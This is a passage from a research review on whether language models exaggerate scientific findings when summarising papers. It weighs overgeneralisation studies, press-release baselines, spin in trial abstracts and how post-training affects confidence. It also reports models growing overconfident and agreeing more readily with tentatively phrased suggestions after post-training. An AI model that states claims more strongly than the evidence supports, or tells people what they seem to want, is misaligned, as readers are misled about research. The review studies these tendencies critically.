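Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. With the simple prompt, the rate rose from 51% for LLaMA 2 to 89% for LLaMA 3.3, and from 19% for Claude 2 to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But for OpenAI's models it rose from 34% to 65% and then fell to 41% with ChatGPT-4.5. This trend is too mixed to show how models released since then behave.

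Two researchers coded every text, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing which came from models. The paper mentions blinding only for the third coder, so the other two may have known. Their agreement with the third was high, which makes a large bias unlikely.

### Prompts and temperature

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for five of the six models that received all three prompts, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee describe summaries as about twice as likely to generalise under the accuracy prompt, but this again treats an odds ratio (1.90) as a ratio of rates. Across the six models, the number of generalised summaries of medical abstracts rose from 315 to 386 out of 600, or about 1.2 times as many. DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the extra 71.

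Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test this. Summary length could also explain the result. Their prompts asked for "systematic, detailed, and faithful" summaries. More detailed summaries are usually longer, and a summary counts as generalised if it contains even one broad sentence. If each sentence has a 20% chance of being broad, a three-sentence summary has a 49% chance of counting as generalised, and a six-sentence summary has a 74% chance. The regressions did not adjust for length, so the accuracy prompt may have produced more sentences rather than broader ones.

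The systematic prompt made no significant difference overall, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 46% to 68% and LLaMA 3.3's fell from 89% to 76%.

Lowering the temperature had a larger effect. In the 400 summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee collected at a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If 60% of summaries generalise at 0.7, for example, about 26% would at 0. Given the margin of error, that 26% could be anywhere from 15% to 43%. Most people use chatbots through a website or app that doesn't let them change the temperature, and summaries from the websites did not differ significantly from those at 0.7.

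Repeating the tests on abstracts made no significant difference either. These models therefore overgeneralised consistently, at least for this kind of text.

### Model summaries and expert digests

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 model summaries of 100 full articles on clinical studies with existing digests of the same articles from NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the model summaries as in the digests (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

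Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, repeats the paper's claim that chatbots were "nearly five times as likely" as people to generalise. It also says that up to 73% of the summaries contained "inaccurate conclusions", but the coders judged whether a conclusion was broader than the source text, not whether it was wrong.

Five times as likely would be right only if the digests almost never generalised. If a share *r* of the digests contain a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 means that the model rate is higher by a factor of

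4.85 / (1 + 3.85*r*).

This is close to 4.85 when *r* is near zero, but falls to 3.5 when *r* is 10% and 2.3 when *r* is 30%. If a quarter of the digests had generalised, five times that rate would be 125%.

A quarter is a reasonable guess for the share of digests with generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were about 1.35 times as high in the digests as in the articles, though this difference could be due to chance. If the full articles generalised as often as the medical abstracts (20%), the digest rate would be about 25%. The table uses this guess to convert the odds ratios for each set of 100 summaries into rates.

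| Summaries | Odds ratio against the digests | Estimated share generalised | Times the digest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.1 | 41% | 1.6 |
| ChatGPT-4, first test | 3.5 | 54% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, second test | 3.2 | 52% | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, third test | 6.5 | 68% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 85% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 91% | 3.6 |
| All 600 | 4.85 | 62% | 2.5 |

On these figures, the models generalised about two and a half times as often as the experts, which is still a large difference. All the odds ratios in the table are statistically significant except the lowest, for GPT-4 Turbo, which narrowly misses the stricter threshold Peters and Chin-Yee set because they ran several analyses.

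The overall figure depends heavily on which models Peters and Chin-Yee included. ChatGPT-4 ran on GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so one model from 2023 produced two-thirds of the summaries. The newer ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did much worse. The comparison included no Claude model, although Claude had been the most faithful family on the abstracts. The study therefore shows that some widely used models generalised more than these experts, but not that models as a whole did.

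### Whether the digests are a fair comparison

The views about human writing and post-training are both possible explanations for why models exaggerate. A third view is that the evidence for models exaggerating more than people is doubtful, because the model and human texts were not comparable.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the digest writers are experts writing for experts, and that people in university media offices or marketing departments may overgeneralise more because they have stronger reasons to hype research. The British and Dutch studies of press releases found that 20% to 33% of releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. But Peters and Chin-Yee didn't measure causal claims, so their rates aren't comparable with those.

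The study mostly measured tense. Its published breakdown for the four older models covers eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that overgeneralised is the same as the number that changed from the past tense to the present. This is because a generic is by definition in the present tense, so a summary of a restricted abstract could hardly count as overgeneralised without a change of tense.

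A change of tense matters less to the public than to specialists. In the 2026 survey by Peters and colleagues, putting a conclusion in the past tense instead of the generic form lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' ratings by about a quarter of a point more. Peters and colleagues concede that past-tense wording may do less to prevent overgeneralisation than people often assume. A doctor who reads "lowers" instead of "lowered" in a digest may well infer a broader claim, but a layperson would probably have read "lowered" quite broadly anyway.

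Grawitch argues more generally, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, that the study could not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference, because it measured how far summaries departed from the wording of the abstract. Abstracts in elite journals are among the most cautious texts that scientists write, and the same scientists often generalise much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means, which requires some inference.

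This objection applies to some of the study's examples. One abstract reported that shedding of the herpes virus HSV-1 "was frequent" after a first genital infection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "is common". Most doctors would draw that inference themselves, and reading it would harm few patients.

At least some of the summaries did claim more than the evidence supported, so Grawitch goes too far in treating the results as only a matter of textual fidelity. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a cause and would move the claim from the third level to the seventh on the Cardiff scale.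 Other researchers found a procedure for blocked leg arteries safe and feasible, and DeepSeek called it "safe and effective". Grawitch is right that the study doesn't show how many of its cases are like these.

The discussion-section argument is also weaker for the 600 article summaries, because the models had the whole article and Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the articles as well as with the digests. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles.

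Their papers respond to some of the other points. They argue that an abstract is itself a summary written by people, so a model told to summarise it faithfully should stay close to it. The 2026 paper adds that a generic claim can mislead even when many studies support it, because it hides how much people differ. A patient who reads that a drug "reduces pain" may not realise that it does nothing for many people who take it. This is a good reason to avoid generic claims, but it applies equally to those written by people, so it doesn't help to show that models exaggerate more than people do.

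### Other human baselines

The models look better when compared with less careful writers. The closest human figures on breadth come from Wührl and colleagues, whose annotators found that 43% of news sentences and 67% of tweets were more general than the matching sentence in the paper. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48% of the medical abstracts and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71%. By this comparison, ChatGPT-4o was about as bad as the news, LLaMA 3.3 was about as bad as Twitter, and the newer Claude models and DeepSeek did better than either.

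The comparison is very rough. Wührl and colleagues scored single sentences, whereas a whole summary counts as generalised if any sentence in it is. People also narrowed claims much more often than models did, in 29% of the news pairs and 17% of the tweets, compared with 2% to 5% of the newer models' summaries. Some of that difference may be noise, because annotators who often disagree will record changes in both directions. If the difference is real, people sometimes broaden claims and sometimes narrow them, while models much more consistently broaden them.

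Even experts writing for other experts may generalise freely in short summaries of the papers they cite. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 such summaries that researchers had added to the reference lists of their articles, mostly about papers in biology and medicine. In the example they print, a researcher describes a study of milk production in dairy cattle as showing how to map genes in "farm animals". The description is in the present tense and extends the result from cows to other livestock.

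Lyu and Ke had five models, including Llama 4 and Qwen3, summarise the same abstracts. On average, 33% to 40% of the words in the models' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers' summaries. The models stayed closer to the original wording, which is some reason to doubt that they exaggerated more. However, Lyu and Ke did not measure exaggeration, and changing a single word, such as "was" to "is", can exaggerate a finding. Four of the five models also wrote much longer summaries than the researchers, who averaged 25 words. Any comparison that counts a summary as generalised because of a single sentence would have to account for this difference in length.

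### Advice in press releases and model summaries

Advice is the only category that researchers have coded in both press releases and model summaries. A summary adds advice when it recommends something and the abstract only describes a result. For example, one abstract stated that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 wrote that government communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

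The table shows how often the older models added or removed advice in summaries of the 200 abstracts.

| Model and prompt | Added advice | Removed advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 3 (1.5%) | 4 (2%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple | 5 (2.5%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 5 (2.5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Claude 2, simple | 6 (3%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, systematic | 3 (1.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
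| GPT-4 Turbo, systematic | 1 (0.5%) | 10 (5%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 7 (3.5%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) |

In total, the models added advice in 40 of 1,600 summaries and removed it in 58. They removed advice more often than they added it, except with the accuracy prompt.

British university press releases exaggerated advice in 85 of the 213 cases where the paper, the release or the news gave any. The model rates are out of all 200 abstracts, so the comparable rate for press releases is 85 out of all 462, or 18%. Press officers therefore appear to have exaggerated advice several times as often as these models did.

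Part of the gap comes from the choice of texts. The Cardiff releases were all about health, while half of the abstracts came from general science journals and may have given little reason to offer advice. If all the added advice was in summaries of medical abstracts, the rates for those summaries would be twice as high, ranging from 1% to 10% across models. Releases from leading journals are also a closer match than university releases, because the Lancet, the BMJ, Science and Nature appear in both samples. Those journal releases exaggerated advice in 56 of 534 cases, or about 10%. The highest possible model rate is about the same, and the others are lower.

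The coding also differs, in ways that bias the comparison in opposite directions. Suppose a paper recommends in its discussion section, but not in its abstract, that doctors consider a new screening test. If a press officer writes that readers should ask for the test, the Cardiff coders would count this as exaggerated because the advice now addresses the public. Under the overgeneralisation codes it would not count, since both the paper and the release recommend something. If a model sees only the abstract and writes that doctors should consider the test, Peters and Chin-Yee would count this as added advice. The Cardiff coders would not, because they also read the discussion section.

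The studies also differ in what they count as advice. DeepSeek described the artery procedure as "a safe and effective treatment option", which Peters and Chin-Yee give as an example of moving from description to recommendation. The phrase contains no explicit recommendation, so the Cardiff coders would probably have rated it as implicit advice at most.

The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that these models exaggerated more than press officers did, though it can't show that they exaggerated less. It also provides little evidence about later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned findings that supported a Mediterranean diet into a statement that the diet "should be considered", but the published tables don't show how often the newer models made this kind of change.

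### A trial at Science's press office

A more direct test is to give the same papers to press officers and to models, as the team that writes press summaries for Science and its sister journals did through 2024. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, described it in an interview for The Last Word on Nothing (*Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*) and on the Grammar Girl podcast (*What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*).

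Each week the team gave ChatGPT Plus two papers that the team's writers had already covered, about 64 in all. The prompts asked for a general summary, a more precise one and one that followed the team's template. The writers rated the summaries on how compelling they were and whether the team could publish them alongside its own. The average scores were between 2 and 3 out of 5.

Some of the complaints were about exaggeration. ChatGPT called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team eventually told it to stop. For a paper reporting a correlation between children's body mass index and schizophrenia, it suggested the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt said ChatGPT had confused correlation with causation a few times.

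This doesn't show that ChatGPT exaggerated more than the press officers, who treated their own summaries as the standard and did not check them for exaggeration. A few cases in 64 papers may be no more than the human rate. In 2011, press releases from leading journals, including Science, exaggerated 21% of the causal claims that the Cardiff coders could score.

The writers also knew which summaries were ChatGPT's, and people whose jobs a chatbot might replace have a reason to mark it down. Eisenstadt gave a sensible reason for the design. A writer who has covered a paper will notice if a summary leaves out the sample size or the fact that the study was in mice, but an outside reader might not. Researchers could guard against bias and still catch such omissions by having blinded coders read the paper and then score both versions, as the Cardiff team did for releases and news.

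*LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026) also deals with press releases written by models. It includes a prompt for grading a release from 1 to 3 on how well it places a paper among related research, and the top grade requires "highlighting the innovation of the paper". A release could exaggerate and still get the top grade, and this criterion might even encourage exaggeration.

### Later models

The ten models in the 2025 study are now old, and there is little evidence on their successors. The 2026 survey included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not have them write summaries.

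Grawitch ran the three prompts from Peters and Chin-Yee's study on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the article reporting that study as the source text. The summaries did not reliably show the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch calls this evidence anecdotal, and the choice of article weakens it further. The article's abstract concludes in the present tense that the results "indicate a strong bias in many widely used LLMs", so the article would probably count as generalised under the study's codes. If so, no summary of it could have counted as an overgeneralisation.

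## Whether models pass on exaggeration already in the paper

A summary can mislead readers even when the model adds nothing, because the abstract may already contain exaggeration. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, which found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field of medicine.

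A model could therefore exaggerate because of a general tendency learned in pretraining or post-training, or because it copies the exaggeration in the text it is given. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same model two abstracts of the same trial, one with spin and one without. A general tendency should affect both answers about equally, so any difference between them comes mainly from the abstracts. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 22 models in *Caught in the Web of Words*.

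### Ratings of treatments in spun abstracts

The test used 30 abstracts of cancer trials that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had prepared for an experiment with cancer specialists in 2014. None of the trials had a statistically significant main result, but every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron and colleagues had written a second version of each abstract without the spin, within 25 words of the original length. They had replaced the treatment names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew about a drug.

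Yun and colleagues asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings were on average 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports a difference of 0.71 points for the specialists (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

The difference was above 0.71 for all 22 models, ranging from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Both are small models with medical training. Medical training had little effect overall, as the seven medical models averaged 3.41 and the other 15 averaged 3.37.

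A higher rating for the spun abstract isn't always a mistake. In one trial, 400 women with advanced breast cancer received either treatment A or another cancer drug. The original abstract called treatment A "at least as effective" as the other drug, while the rewritten one called it "not more effective". It also left out some figures that favoured treatment A and added two outcomes that did not clearly favour it. The two versions therefore gave readers different evidence, and a drug that works as well as an existing one could still benefit patients. But both points apply to the specialists too, and their ratings differed much less.

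Specialists are a demanding human baseline. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* tested 900 patients and caregivers with news stories instead of abstracts, and these readers also thought treatments were more likely to help when the story contained spin. Nobody has given laypeople and these models the same texts, so the results don't show that spin affects models more than it affects the general public.

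### Spin in plain-language summaries

Yun and colleagues also had each model explain the abstracts in language a fifth grader (about ten years old) could understand. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. All three again gave treatments higher ratings when the original abstract contained spin. The difference was 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B.

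In one example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a neutral and a spun abstract of a trial in children with leukaemia. For the neutral abstract, it wrote that treatment A "wasn't better than the regular medicine". For the spun one, it wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, but also that using treatment A "was a good thing for survival". The second summary could easily give a parent more hope than the trial justified.

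The differences are almost the same as when the three models rated the original abstracts (2.50, 3.57 and 4.40 points), so simplifying the abstracts did little to remove the spin. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models amplified the spin or only carried it over. If a model exaggerated the benefit equally in both summaries, both ratings would rise and the difference would stay the same.

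The grading is another weakness. No people read the summaries, and the size of the difference depended more on which model graded a summary than on which model wrote it.

### Why detecting spin is not enough

When Yun and colleagues asked the models directly whether an abstract contained spin, their average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97 and GPT-4o Mini 0.85, while some of the weakest models gave the same answer for every abstract.

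A more detailed prompt may help models recognize spin. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its forms, then tested it four times on each of 60 abstracts from the 2014 cancer study. It was right in 230 of 240 tests, and in all ten errors it reported spin in an abstract that had none.

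Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which almost always detected spin, still rated treatments 2.50 points higher when the abstract contained it. Differences between the two prompts probably explain much of this. The detection prompt defined spin and gave examples, such as emphasising a secondary outcome. The rating prompt didn't mention spin and allowed only a number as the answer, so the model couldn't write down the trial's main result, or note that the conclusion didn't match it, before choosing a score. A model that can detect spin may not check for it when given a different task.

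The specialists had the same problem to a lesser degree. They rated the trials with spun abstracts 0.59 points less rigorous but still rated the treatments as more beneficial.

Models can often identify a trial's result when asked about it directly. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had achieved its main goal. The best model, o1, was right 97% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 92% when given only the abstract's conclusion. These trials were not chosen for spin, so the task was easier than the one with the 30 cancer abstracts.

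o1 classified ten failed trials as successful when given only the conclusion, but not when given the full abstract. Six of those conclusions did not mention the main outcome. Two others were worded accurately, but o1 misidentified the comparison treatment, which had done better, as the new one. Unclear writing, as well as spin, can therefore cause errors when a model is given only the conclusion.

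### Prompts that reduced the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three remedies. In the first, the prompt stated correctly whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, it stated the model's own earlier answer, right or wrong. In the third, the model had to decide whether there was spin and then rate the treatment in the same response. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for spun abstracts than for neutral ones.

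| Model | No remedy | Correct label | Model's own label | Detect spin, then rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
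| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |

Having the models detect spin first reduced the difference for all 22 of them, including those that were poor at detecting it. On average, this also worked better than giving them the correct label, which is surprising because their own answers were often wrong. Perhaps a model makes more use of a judgement it has just written down.

However, all three prompts also told the model to treat an abstract with spin more sceptically. A model could follow this instruction by slightly lowering its rating for any abstract labelled as spun, without understanding the trial any better. AlpaCare 7B seems to have overcorrected, since it rated treatments lower when the abstract contained spin. A test with the detection question but without the instruction would show how much each contributes.

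The remedies were also tested only on ratings, where a model can correct for exaggeration by lowering a score. They may work for summaries too, but a summary has to explain what the trial found.

### Weaker results on a larger set

Thirty abstracts about cancer are a narrow sample, so Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions of these abstracts, so the set is partly synthetic.

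The effect was weaker. Average detection accuracy fell to 0.60, and the difference in ratings was 1.99 points. Correct labels cut this difference to 1.05, but the models' own labels left it almost unchanged at 2.00, perhaps because so many were wrong. Detecting spin first helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts, and correct labels now worked best. The summaries still contained spin, with differences of 0.80 to 1.70 points depending on the grader.

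GPT-4o may have left some spin in its neutral versions, which would shrink the difference in ratings between the two versions. No specialists rated these abstracts, so this set can't show whether spin affected the models more than it affects people.

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more recent evidence that wording affects models' judgments, though it used Chinese news headlines rather than research summaries. It reports that four families of models rated the headlines' misleadingness and seriousness differently depending on how they were framed.

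### Abstracts compared with discussions

Even without spin, an abstract may state a result more firmly than the rest of the paper. Mike Thelwall tested this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, using papers from eight journals published by MDPI. He gave the full text of each paper to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the authors claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Between 193 and 2,955 papers per journal had scores for all three sections.

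The discussion had the weakest claims in six of the journals, which covered agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. The abstract had the strongest claims in healthcare and chemistry, but in some other journals the conclusions were stronger.

The model read the whole paper before scoring each section, so the study did not test how a model would interpret the abstract alone. No people checked the scores. Thelwall argues that human checks were unnecessary because the question was how models interpret the text, but results from one model don't show how other models would interpret it.

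Human reviewers have found a similar pattern in medicine. Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, examined 93 heart trials whose main results were not statistically significant. They found spin in 48% of abstract conclusions, 38% of discussions and 54% of main-text conclusions. Here too, spin was less common in the discussions than in the conclusions, though the differences are uncertain with so few trials.

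Sometimes the abstract is more cautious than the full text. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) found 19 papers in The BMJ whose abstracts consistently avoided causal language. In 11 of them, the full text suggested that the researchers were looking for a causal effect, for example because they used methods meant to estimate one.

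### What happens when the abstract is the standard

Most of the model summaries in Peters and Chin-Yee's study were of abstracts, and the researchers used those abstracts as the standard. This measures what a model adds but misses what it copies. If *R* is the strength of the claim in the retelling, *A* its strength in the abstract and *E* the strength that the evidence supports, then

*R* − *E* = (*R* − *A*) + (*A* − *E*).

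A comparison with the abstract measures only the difference between the model's claim and the abstract's (*R* − *A*). Suppose a study supports only a correlation (level 3 on the claim-strength scale), but a model writes that napping "can lower" blood pressure (level 6). The model's exaggeration score is 3 if the abstract kept to level 3 and 0 if the abstract made the same claim as the model, although readers would be equally misled either way. The levels are a ranking, so the subtraction is only illustrative.

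The same model can therefore seem more faithful when it summarises worse papers. Readers may also encounter exaggeration much more often than models add it, because they see whatever the models copied as well.

The choice of standard also affects comparisons between models and people. Sumner and colleagues compared press releases and news with the strongest statement in either the abstract or the discussion. Including the discussion can only raise the standard, so this method finds no more exaggeration than using the abstract alone would. The difference may be small if discussions are usually more cautious than abstracts, but a long discussion can contain a sentence bolder than anything in the abstract.

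With news stories, the choice of which section of the paper to compare against can reverse the result. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* used trained models to compare 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and news. Journalists tended to state findings less strongly than the abstract but more strongly than the limitations section.

Replacing the abstract with the discussion would not solve the problem, because Khan and colleagues found spin in more than a third of discussions. A summary that copied spin would count as exaggerated only under a standard based on the paper's evidence, like the one in *RIGOURATE*.

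Developers also use abstracts as reference summaries when they train and test systems that summarise full papers. *Less is More* (Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas, 2026) checked 10,000 biomedical abstracts against their articles. On one automatic measure of how well the article supported the abstract, the average score was 0.850 out of 1, but the lowest tenth scored below 0.667. These scores are only a rough guide, because the measure worked on just 5,775 of the abstracts and often disagreed with the other measures.

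As with the BBC summaries in XSum, training a model to match spun abstracts could teach it to add spin, even when it has the full article. In tests that compare summaries with these abstracts, a more careful summary would score worse. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues found that training on better-supported abstracts gave better results than training on the same number of randomly chosen ones.

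## Whether the habit appears before or after post-training

The human-writing view predicts that base models already exaggerate, while the post-training view predicts that exaggeration appears mainly in the assistants built from them. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show which view is right. Other researchers have compared base models with assistants, but the comparisons below measured hedges, writing style or confidence rather than exaggeration of research.

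### Hedges and writing style

The most direct evidence on hedges comes from very old models. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of GPT-3, mostly using prompts that asked for an expression of certainty. The base model and a version trained on example answers both used hedges more often than emphatic phrases, but the version trained on human ratings used emphatic phrases more often. The same reversal occurred between the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2.

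This supports the post-training view, but only for hedges about the model's own answer. An assistant could drop those hedges and still keep hedges about the evidence. Liu and Cohan, whose 13 models had all been post-trained, list the effect of the training method on hedging as an open question.

Writing style also changes after pretraining. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models the openings of more than 8,000 human texts, including academic articles and news, and had them write the next 500 words. The Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features about as often as people did, but the assistants did not. For example, the assistants used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. However, all four Llama 3 models, including the base ones, used words that weaken a claim, such as "barely"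 and "nearly", less often than people.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue each one from its midpoint. The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. All but one of these words were also more common in the assistant's text than in the second halves the scientists had written.

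Some of these words suggest more emphasis and others more caution. "Underscore", as in "these findings underscore the need for screening", rose from 4 to 125 uses per million words. "Generalizability", which scientists often use in caveats about small samples, rose from 2 to 79. Counts of single words can't show whether the assistant's claims were stronger overall. The models also had to invent the results, so there was no original claim to exaggerate.

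Juzek and Ward asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts, and people chose the one with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Even this slight preference could change a model's wording a lot if the penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour is small.

### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training usually makes models more confident. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) asked three base models and their assistant versions how likely their answers were to be right. Stated confidence was higher in the assistant version for all nine combinations of model and question set.

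Higher confidence after post-training can be an improvement. On school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% while its accuracy stayed at 82%, so the base model had been underconfident and the assistant's confidence was closer to its accuracy. On harder exam questions, its confidence rose from 48% to 92%, but its accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence by the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. They asked the models 22,267 trivia questions and called an answer confident if the average probability was at least 95%. Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in five assistants as in their base models.

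They also tested each saved version of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table's last column is calculated from their figures.

| Version of the model | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% (63 answers) | 6.5% | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 1.2% (258) | 13.3% | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 2.8% (621) | 21.3% | 12% |
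| After training on checkable answers | 3.8% (852) | 24.6% | 13% |

The model became more confident in general, but its confident errors rose faster than its confident correct answers. Every stage contributed, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause.

These probabilities reveal little about wording, since a model can assign 99% probability to the word "may". But they suggest that post-training could also increase exaggeration by concentrating probability on the most likely words. This has much the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, so it could strengthen an already common habit even if raters had no preference for broad claims.

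The chat format also increases overconfidence. Chatbot software puts hidden markers around each message, and base models normally run without them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six assistants with and without these markers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.1 percentage points larger in the assistants than in their base models, and the markers added another 2.7 points.

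Huang and colleagues likewise attribute most of the effect to the training itself, but the chat format plays a larger role in their counts. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 as an assistant without the chat format and 637 with it, so about 85% of the increase appeared only in the chat format. That share was 66% for Qwen3 8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. Models learn how to respond to the chat format during post-training, so the increase is still an effect of post-training. But testing summaries with only plain prompts could miss much of it.

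### Why one open model is not enough

Post-training can also make models more reliable. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B made more well-supported factual claims after preference training, but also declined to answer more often. Training on checkable answers then raised the share of its claims that were supported.

The effects also vary between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined how much each stage narrowed the range of stories a model might write, and found that this depended on the training recipe and the model's size.

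*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) has a useful design for testing exaggeration because it applies the same test to saved versions of four open models. The test asks a model to confirm a choice, such as a name for a cat, with either "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?". The base models agreed about equally often with both. The finished assistants agreed 10 to 28 percentage points more often with "maybe", so this difference came from post-training.

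Parikh also found that many recent frontier models agree less often with the "right?" version than with a neutral question, but none of the four open models did so at any stage. Studying open models might similarly fail to show how ChatGPT or Claude came to exaggerate.

### What differences between models suggest

The wide gap between assistants favours the view that the habit comes from post-training, since they probably learned from much of the same web text. With the simple prompt, the odds of a generalised summary were 18 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Preference training could produce a gap that large from the same starting point.

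It is weak evidence, though. Neither Anthropic nor Meta has published its pretraining text, so the models may already have differed before post-training. Peters and Chin-Yee also tested them differently, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its website, which may add hidden instructions, and LLaMA 3.3 through a programming interface.

Human writing also varies about as much as these models do, since most of the general science abstracts in the study made generalised claims and most of the medical ones did not. Two models could have learned both styles from the same pretraining text, with one summarising in the broader style and the other in the narrower. Post-training would then probably determine which style each model uses.

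A fairer comparison would use two assistants built from the same base model, such as Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Any consistent difference between their summaries would have to come from post-training, though the comparison would not show how much of the habit both had inherited from the base model.

### What newer models suggest

Of the increases between older and newer models, the large one from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 comes from the cleanest comparison, because both models have 70 billion parameters and Peters and Chin-Yee ran them the same way at the same temperature.

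People's writing about research is unlikely to have changed that much between the two models, so the rise is hard to explain if models simply copy a fixed human rate. But post-training may not be responsible, because Meta changed the pretraining as well. Researchers would need to test the base versions of both models to find out which change mattered.

### Experiments that would decide the matter

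Researchers could run experiments on open models to decide between the explanations. The *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists versions from different stages of training and names the datasets used for pretraining and post-training. The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Habit comes mainly from human writing | Habit comes mainly from post-training | Post-training amplifies an inherited habit |
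|---|---|---|---|
| A base model and its assistant summarise the same papers | Both exaggerate at about the same rate | The base model rarely exaggerates and the assistant often does | The base model exaggerates about as often as people, and the assistant more often |
| Prompts ask for a press release, a news story or an expert digest | Rates differ between genres as they do in human writing, before and after post-training | The assistant's rate is high in every genre | The genres keep their human order, but the assistant's rates are all higher |
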